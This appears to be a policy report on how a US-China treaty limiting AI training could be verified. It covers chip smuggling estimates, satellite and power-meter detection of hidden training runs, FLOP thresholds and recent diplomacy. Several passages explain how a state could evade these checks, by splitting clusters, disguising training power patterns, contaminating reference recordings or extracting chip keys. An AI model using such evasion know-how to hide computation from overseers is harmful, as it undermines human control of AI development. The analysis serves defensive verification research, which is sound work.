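Epoch AI built its estimate partly from a material balance for memory. China has made little high-bandwidth memory of its own, and each chip that uses it needs a known amount, so the supply of memory limits the number of chips:

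| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |

Half the total falls outside the balance, because the 950PR does not need the scarce memory. Epoch AI took its 950PR figure from a press report of Huawei's plans. Its total of 1.5 million chips matches another press report, but both reports may rest on what Huawei hoped to ship.

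The supply chain has also leaked where it has the fewest suppliers. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of advanced silicon wafers from TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before a US ban took effect.

### Counting the chips that smugglers move

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many arrived anyway. The first adds up the shipments alleged in indictments and press investigations outside China, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method relies on journalists' reporting inside China, and multiplies the number of dealers they counted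 by the amount dealers said they each sell.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from shipments | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from dealers | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
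| Epoch AI, combined | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimate in the first row comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which announced it in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). The other ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

The estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's dealer method uses CNAS's assumptions about the number of dealers and how much each sells. Epoch AI's two methods are a better check on each other, though both use a few of the same cases.

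The largest unknown in the shipment method is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate of total smuggling is eight times larger at 10 per cent than at 80. The share also depends on how much effort goes into looking, and CNAS (2025) notes that the enforcement budget of the American agency responsible for the controls has shrunk in real terms.

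One case resembles the discrepancies that nuclear inspectors look for. According to Bloomberg, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

The other discrepancy is in customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two customs services classify shipments or record which country they came from. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to trace restricted chips, and found universities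 among the likely buyers.

Much of this evidence exists because people in China had little reason to hide it. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise. If China signed a treaty limiting its own chips and then decided to cheat, it could tell the dealers to stop advertising and the universities to stop publishing their purchases. A treaty would have to replace those sources with declarations and inspections.

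### A material balance for chips

Suppose a country has one million H100-class chips and inspectors can estimate the total to within 10 per cent. The National Academies' calculation for plutonium works here with only the units changed. As before, the margin covers 95 per cent of estimates, so one standard deviation is about 51,000 chips. If the country hides *h* chips, its chance of escaping is

Φ((100,000 − *h*) ÷ 51,000)

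For 20,000 chips this is Φ(1.57), or 94 per cent.

To see what those chips could do, take the H100's speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

20,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

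where FLOP means single arithmetic operations. This is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment when better data are unavailable. At that rate, 20,000 chips and their equipment would draw about 24 megawatts. Cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40 per cent, bringing the total to about 30 megawatts, enough for roughly 30,000 American homes by another Epoch AI comparison.

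| Chips hidden | Chance of escape | FLOP in 90 days | Power, including cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 94% | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 30 MW |
| 50,000 | 84% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | about 80 MW |
| 100,000 | 50% | 3 × 10²⁶ | about 160 MW |
| 200,000 | 2.5% | 6 × 10²⁶ | about 320 MW |

The calculation assumes that the state can connect all the hidden chips well enough to use them in one training run, and that few of them break. If developers train at 8-bit precision, as Epoch AI thinks most leading ones now do, the same chips could do up to twice as much computation.

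Whether 20,000 chips matter depends on the limit the treaty sets. They would be enough to exceed a limit set at the level of GPT-4. But they would have less than 2 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest, so a country could not use them to keep up with the leading American developers.

The 10 per cent margin is optimistic for China today. Epoch AI's figures imply that China acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Even if that figure is exactly right, adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips gives a total between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. The amount a state can hide with 94 per cent confidence is always a fifth of the margin, so a state whose stock of one million chips is known only to within 40 per cent could hide 80,000.

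Smuggling also breaks the assumption that the inspectors' estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If they know nothing about 100,000 smuggled chips, their estimate will be 100,000 too low on average. A state that leaves exactly those chips off its declaration will then pass the inspectors' check 97.5 per cent of the time, as often as an honest state would. The missing chips create no gap between the declaration and the estimate because they are in neither, just as Soviet missiles that the CIA hadn't counted added nothing to its estimate of Soviet spending.

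### Looking for the building

If the balance can miss 20,000 chips, inspectors would need some other way to find the data centre that holds them. Each kind of evidence available without the host's permission has its own blind spot:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many chips exist | Smuggled parts, and where the chips went |
| Company spending | Large purchases | Price differences and secret buyers |
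| Satellite photographs | Construction, cooling and generators | Small or ordinary-looking sites, and the type of chip |
| Infrared images | Whether a building is giving off heat | What is producing the heat |
| Electricity use | A large new load | A load on a site that already uses a lot |
| Informants | Chip types, plans and purposes | Whatever few people know |

Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They estimate the building's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and its computing capacity from that power and the likely type of chip. Their power estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of other available figures for the same sites. They think 80 per cent of their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

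The method can go badly wrong if analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooler for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the work.

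Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much analysts can learn about a Chinese computing site by watching it over time. Workers began clearing land for this Inner Mongolian campus in October 2023. By March 2026 one building had vapour over its cooling towers, while a second had no vapour over its towers and still had a crane overhead. In May the second building had cars parked in front and coloured streaks on its fans. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves a streak. By August the analysts counted three working buildings with 170 megawatts of computing equipment, which they estimated to be about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

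Horinger was built openly, however. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced when one of the buildings had passed a completion check. The analysts also couldn't rely on photographs alone for their estimate, and assumed the site used particular Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes a site with almost the same power, 169 megawatts, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because the analysts think it uses Nvidia's slower H20. Guessing the wrong chip for a building of this size could make an estimate of its computing capacity wrong by a factor of 2.5.

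Public surveys of AI data centres are improving quickly. 404 Media reported that Epoch AI's database covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 per cent in September 2026, across 86 sites, and the latest estimate is 46 per cent, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The analysts have concentrated on big sites and on the United States, so most of the remaining capacity is probably uncounted rather than hidden. They acknowledge that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted AI clusters using Epoch AI data up to July 2025, treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

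Even if a survey had a 46 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, finding nothing would lower a 10 per cent suspicion only to about 6 per cent. The chance of finding a 30-megawatt site is probably much smaller. Hanso (2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, most of them built for ordinary computing. A state could also divide 20,000 chips among four sites of about 8 megawatts each, although the training run might then be slower. A hidden cluster is therefore closer to a centrifuge plant than to a plutonium reactor in how hard it is to find.

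Infrared images can show whether a building is running, but the best ones Epoch AI uses come from drones, which a secretive state would not let near the site. Electricity figures are useful when the grid operator publishes them or local officials require permits. An intelligence agency might obtain them secretly, but it would still have to work out how much of the electricity went to the chips and how much to other machines on the same supply.

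People can supply details that photographs don't show. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference (running finished models) rather than training. The sources were unnamed, and the plan may not be carried out, but it can still be checked against the production estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only twice that many 950DTs in 2026, so the installation would probably take some time.

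The treaty case would be harder. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start quickly, but their success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. The electricians and network engineers who built a data centre might not know that the government had left it off a list.

### How chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium made in 1950 is still usable in a weapon, so nuclear inspectors have to reconstruct decades of production. Chips lose their value much sooner. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Relative to new supply, a hidden stock of fixed size would therefore be only a sixteenth as important after three years. Inspectors could concentrate on the last few years of production, for which factory records should be fairly complete.

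This advantage has a limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that more efficient training methods let developers do more with the same chips, so an old cluster might become able to produce a model the treaty was meant to prevent. A state could also hide chips and claim to have scrapped them. The claim would be plausible because chips wear out and owners replace them, and inspectors would face the same difficulty as with Iraq's missing anthrax. Requiring owners to destroy old chips in front of inspectors would avoid this problem.

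The scale of civilian production makes small diversions hard to notice. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The 20,000 hidden chips in the example would be 1 per cent of that H100-equivalent total. The world's stock had reached 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Thousands of companies have good reasons to own AI chips, so an unexplained owner is less suspicious than one holding weapons-grade plutonium, which few civilian buyers want.

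Chips also leave no residue that a swipe sample could detect, so inspectors cannot swab an empty room to learn whether it once held a cluster. A data centre also has no equivalent of a reactor's graphite. Chips do have serial numbers, however, so if the manufacturer hands over its records, inspectors can ask about a particular missing chip, which they could not do with a gram of plutonium. Future chips might also report their own location, but present ones are too easy to tamper with.

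### Does spending reveal more than it did about the Soviet Union?

Many AI companies and their suppliers publish audited accounts every quarter, whereas Moscow published one defence figure a year and the CIA had nothing comparable for Soviet missiles. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes combining these accounts with company announcements and press reports to estimate how many chips of each type have been sold. An analyst can compare what Nvidia earned with what its biggest customers say they spent, and the prices come from actual sales.

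Estimating computing power from spending still requires knowing which chips a company bought and at what price. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT. A company that reported spending $10 billion on chips could have bought 250,000 B300s or twice as many 950DTs, and the B300s would have more than three times the total arithmetic speed. If it paid smugglers' prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, it might have only 125,000 to 170,000 B300s.

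The same ambiguity affects estimates of smuggled memory. Two distributors of Samsung products have reported sharp increases in monthly revenue, and some analysts suspect that they were selling restricted memory to China. To estimate the amount smuggled, Epoch AI attributes revenue above a normal level to smuggling and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, but it calls the result highly speculative. Memory prices have been rising, so revenue could jump even if the distributors shipped no more memory than before. The CIA's estimate of Soviet spending similarly jumped in 1976 mostly because of prices.

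Accounts are also better at showing who owns chips than who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers rent the chips they train on. In China even the owner can be uncertain. VNET, a data-centre company whose shares trade in New York, says its campus at Ulanqab was built for large language models. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the campus holds 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, is "possibly" the owner and user.

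Official Chinese figures for AI computing capacity are also hard to compare, because they may use different definitions. Trivium China (2026) reports, from state media, that Inner Mongolia has 277 exaflops of AI computing capacity, about 17 per cent of the national total. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, but a chip can perform more operations a second when the numbers are less precise. At 16-bit precision, 277 exaflops would equal the capacity of about 280,000 H100 chips, and at 8-bit about 140,000. Hanso cites a national target for 2025 of 300 exaflops at 32-bit precision. The provincial figure implies a national total of about 1,600 exaflops, so either China reached more than five times its target or the two figures use different measures.

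Some of the spending figures for Chinese sites are calculated from estimates of the sites' power. Epoch AI gives both Horinger and Zhangbei a cost of $6.4 billion because it multiplies each site's estimated power by a standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt. This is the building-block method again, so the figures aren't evidence of actual spending and can't confirm the power estimates used to calculate them.

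At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would cost about $0.9 billion. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of national output in early 2026, or more than $400 billion a year. A hidden cluster would be about a fifth of 1 per cent of that total, too little for an outsider to notice even with good accounts. Spending data help more with the first step of the balance, because sellers' accounts show roughly how many chips left the factories. These data are much more useful to a Chinese analyst studying American companies than to an American studying China, where private firms and provincial governments pay for many of the data centres and outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output.

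## Can outsiders establish what AI chips were used for?

Even a complete list of a country's AI chips would show only what the chips could do. The same cluster can train a model for three months, then answer customers' questions, then analyse photographs for an army, without any change to the building or its cooling. A treaty on AI would therefore need a second set of checks on how the listed chips were used.

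Daley considers a treaty between the United States and China that would require each side to declare in advance any training run above a stated number of FLOP. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare them with the chip inventory and could ask to visit a site. Baker and colleagues divide the checking of known data centres into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place as described (correctness) and that the chips were not used for anything else that broke the rules (completeness).

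### Following one declared run

Suppose the treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre with 50,000 H100-class chips declares how it used them over 90 days. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time:

| Declared use | Share of chip time | Computation possible in that time (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Answering customers | 50% | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
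| Idle or under repair | 10% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 6.5 per cent of the chip time, so it would fit within the time declared as idle. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what the chips did and has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The method works like the material balance used for uranium, but it counts chip-hours instead of kilograms.

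The balance also depends on how efficiently the declared work ran. If the training run used the chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed but the operator claimed 30, a quarter of the time booked for it was free for other work. That time could supply another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, again enough for a hidden run. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an unsolved problem.

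Inspectors might start with the chips' own records. Some AI chips can already prove which software they are running by signing a statement with a secret key inside the chip. But anyone who extracts the key can forge these statements. Scher and Thiergart raise this problem for chips that report their location, and it would also affect activity records.

Inspectors could then repeat samples of the declared work. During training, the operator would periodically save the state of the model and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, a short number that changes if anything in the copy does. Later, inspectors would choose some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat the computation, and check whether it led to the next saved copy. If the operator had divided the run into 1,000 intervals and faked 50, inspectors who repeated 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of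 picking at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

Repeating 60 stretches would take 6 per cent of the original computation, or about 108 days on a separate cluster of 1,000 chips. Both governments would have to trust that the cluster would not leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Repeated computations can also give slightly different results even when the operator is honest, and a dishonest operator might design data or code to pass the check. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared work was genuine, because the chips could also have done other work.

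Network traffic could help with the second task. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would fingerprint and time-stamp all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work accounts for that traffic. The design is still schematic and does not address whether the declared work was allowed.

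Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips training one model together have to share their corrections to it. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), one set of corrections takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending it over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take more than five hours, whereas a training step normally takes seconds. The same link could carry over two million words of text a second, so the chips could still answer customers. However, engineers are finding ways to train with less communication, which would make any given limit less effective.

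Visits could begin without new technology. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and check that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that such access can often substitute for methods that are not ready. But inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Interviews might fill some of that gap, because the researchers running a large training job know what they are training, and investigators could compare their accounts.

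### What a power meter can show

Most of the new experiments concern electricity. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software told training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own sensors and reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. Both methods learn from examples of training, so an unfamiliar disguise can defeat them. One disguise reduced Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate to 43 per cent. Another reduced Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to between 48 and 88 per cent, although a second test raised it again to at least 98 per cent.

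In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 during permitted work and had software flag anything different. The software detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is a good result for one chip running a small model. At the same rate per chip, inspectors watching 50,000 chips separately would get about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain because the test was short. Inspectors could combine readings from many chips, but nobody has shown how well that works.

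The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point, because inspectors have to make them on the operator's chips. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. When some training got into the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors can test for this by running known training on the chips and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm. But in one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor that used contaminated recordings caught ordinary training but missed a better-hidden run.

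An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a training job that discarded every change to the model and so produced nothing.

A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be easier to install and would reveal less about individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how such readings could reveal a large training run. The chips in a run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. In simulations, software that tracked this rhythm as it sped up and slowed down detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

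They then simulated eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The most effective hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87 per cent of the runs. Most of the remaining runs would have gone undetected however long the readings continued. In a small training experiment, this disguise also required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If the same were true of large models, a hidden run in the example would take 12.5 per cent of the chip time instead of 6.5 per cent, which is too much to fit inside the declared idle time. Having to disguise the run from the power meter would therefore make the accounting easier even when the meter did not detect the run.

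These results come from a model of a data centre, because measurements of real ones are proprietary. Finished models processing large batches of text can produce a similar rhythm in power use, and batteries that companies install to protect the grid could smooth it out. Inspectors could move the meter to the chips' side of the battery, but then it might have to go inside the racks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

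### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which they think could eventually verify compliance on its own:

| Layer | What it adds | State of development in 2026 | Main weakness against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detailed record of what chips did | On sale for commercial use | The state may extract keys or tamper with the chips |
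| Network taps | A check on data moving between chips | Designs; the strongest versions need new hardware | Inspectors must trust the devices and the analysis |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | A check that does not rely on the chips | Tests on single chips and in simulations | Disguised work and corrupted reference recordings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Knowledge of purpose and intent | Could start soon | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
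| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Have precedents | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no permission | In use for other purposes | Other governments cannot easily check it |

If three independent layers each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. But the layers are only "largely" independent. For example, analysing network taps and power readings would require trusted computers, and a state that compromised a cluster used for both could defeat two layers at once. Interviews and whistleblowers do not share that weakness, which is a good reason to include them even though nobody can quantify how well they work.

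Scher and Thiergart group their verification mechanisms by what a treaty might require: locating chips, showing that known chips did not carry out a large training run, and confirming the results of safety tests. To confirm those results, inspectors need to know that the model they examined is the one the company uses. Protected hardware could check this by comparing the two models' code and parameters without showing them to anyone. They also consider attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. More speculatively, governments could agree to build AI systems that refuse to help break the treaty.

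In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years, but that most of their other mechanisms needed years of research. The power experiments of 2026 are real progress because they measure detection rates and the resources evasion takes. But none of them tested detection against an opponent with a state's resources, and Kimpson notes that his disguises did not adapt to his detector.

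### Why a FLOP threshold weakens with time

A treaty could fail in its purpose even if every operation were counted correctly, because the amount of computation in a training run is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) nevertheless base a proposed treaty on computation thresholds, since chips are easier to track than ideas. Three developments make these thresholds less useful.

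The first is training spread over several sites. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can do only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, but four such centres working on one model would pass the threshold of 10²⁵. If the sites belong to different companies or are in different countries, inspectors also have to discover that the work was connected. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty may have to cover fairly small data centres.

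Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less computation. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then two years after the treaty was signed, a run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce what had originally taken 10²⁵. Governments could lower the threshold to match, but inspectors in the 50,000-chip data centre would then have to account for all but 1.6 per cent of the chip time, instead of all but 6.5 per cent.

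Developers can also improve a model's answers by running it for longer on each question. This counts as inference, so it uses none of the treaty's training allowance. In the example, the operator could move chips from answering customers to running a permitted model on much harder problems without starting a new training run.

Daley still defends monitoring training computation for now, because a large run needs visible equipment and gives some warning before the model is finished. He regards the threshold as a warning indicator that governments would have to revise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would also restrict some AI research. That could slow efficiency gains, but a few researchers are much harder to monitor than a data centre.

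### Can new tools protect the secrets?

Daley's main argument is that the problems of verification make one another worse. Records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its work. A government that fears such spying will restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty can then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis adds to the fear because it can extract more secrets from the same records, including those collected years earlier, so an improvement in monitoring could make agreement harder.

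Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful because software could do the inspecting. Human inspectors remember what they see, but both sides can check software line by line to make sure it releases only the agreed answer. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has demonstrated part of this with the British government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to each other. The method can also protect the inspectors' secrets, such as the questions in a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons. Those questions may themselves contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw them could train the model to pass.

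The demonstration relied on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it. Harack concedes that companies did not design this technology to withstand the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would oversee. Operators would give inspectors fingerprints of their computations as they ran them, then bring the originals to the centre for checking. He expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

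If such a system worked, it could establish a narrow fact, such as whether a declared run stayed below the threshold, without exposing the model. This would weaken the first step in Daley's loop. The factory sensor designed for the INF Treaty protected secrets in a similar way.

But the software can only check the computations it receives. To show that there were no others, inspectors would still need chip counts and power readings, which also reveal some of the laboratory's activity. Yes-or-no answers reveal more as they accumulate. One data centre answering quarterly would give four answers a year, but 100 data centres answering daily would give 36,500, which might be enough to show when a laboratory starts and abandons projects. Less frequent answers would reveal less, but inspectors would learn of a violation later.

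Daley's loop is not inevitable either. Senators considering the INF Treaty asked for clearer inspection rights, as he would expect, but their demands stopped growing because most of them wanted the treaty.

For commercial AI models, Harack's case is already fairly strong, because a company trying to win customers or satisfy a regulator benefits from proving its claims. For clusters that also do military or intelligence work, Daley is more persuasive today, because a government would have to trust its most valuable secrets to hardware that nobody has tested against an equally capable rival. Daley recommends that governments and companies start those tests before they negotiate, measuring what each system detects and what it leaks. He points out that scientists spent two decades preparing methods for the nuclear test ban, and he does not think an AI treaty can wait that long.

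### What would show that a forbidden run took place?

Suppose the monitors at the 50,000-chip data centre raise an alarm, and Washington or Beijing wants to convince its own legislature and its allies that the other side has cheated. Each piece of evidence would answer a different question:

| Evidence | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Power alarm | The chips did undeclared work | Whether the work was training |
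| Network fingerprints that do not match | The declaration is incomplete or false, if the equipment worked properly | What the chips did instead |
| An engineer's account | The purpose and size of the run | Whether the engineer is telling the truth |
| A copy of the undeclared model | The model exists, and how large it is | How much computation went into it |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | A breach of the duty to cooperate | Whether a forbidden run took place |

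Even a copy of the model would not settle the matter. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters that had trained on 10 trillion tokens would have used

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is just over the threshold. Investigators could count the parameters in the copy, but they would need training records or a witness to establish the number of tokens. With 5 trillion tokens, the same model would have been legal.

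Officials could combine these pieces of evidence using Bayes' rule. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a forbidden training run took place. They judge that such a run would make a power alarm three times as likely, network traffic typical of training eight times as likely, and an engineer's detailed account ten times as likely. If the three are independent, the probability rises to 25 per cent with the alarm, 73 per cent with the traffic and 96 per cent with the account. But an undeclared climate simulation might produce both the alarm and the traffic, in which case the traffic adds much less than a factor of eight. The engineer's account matters most here because it comes from a separate source and addresses what the chips were used for.

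Allies could check some of this more easily than the evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile. If several governments had received the network fingerprints in advance, each could confirm that the operator's records did not match them, without relying on American or Chinese intelligence. Like the mismatched plutonium samples from North Korea, such a mismatch would be good evidence of a false declaration but would not show how serious the violation was.

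Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that a refusal indicates a forbidden run. The first option is safer, because a legislature could establish the refusal without inferring what happened inside the data centre.

Time is a bigger problem than it was with the Krasnoyarsk radar, which took years to build. A training run may last three months, and the developer can copy the finished model in hours. Daley notes that a system that detects the run only after the model has been copied provides information but no warning. He therefore wants checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious run, with consequences that both sides have agreed on in advance.

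### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they have not yet discussed a limit that would need this kind of verification. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the dialogue resulted from the Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced it as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

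In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept US chip export controls out of the discussion. Within days they agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to hold another high-level exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). But VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet working by mid-November. Senior officials were still relying mostly on direct contact.

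Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. The only public evidence of the agreement is therefore one American official's description.

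Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. They also have not defined a major operation or said how much human involvement is enough, such as whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole campaign. Monitoring chips would help little, because a power meter cannot show whether an officer read a recommendation before accepting it. Investigators would need military orders and witnesses, which both armed forces have strong reasons to withhold.

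A government can use the incident channel to warn its rival about a dangerous AI system without opening a data centre to inspection. It can also stay silent, and the other side may never find out. Before the summit, Bessent said the two countries would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI. Sharing these methods could help build the common technical knowledge that Daley recommends, even without a treaty.

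On 24 November, US and Chinese researchers set out three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing involving governments and industry.

Washington has moved faster on domestic checks. On 3 December the White House said that companies in its voluntary AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China has no part in choosing the auditors, so their reports would not give Beijing independent evidence of how American chips were used.
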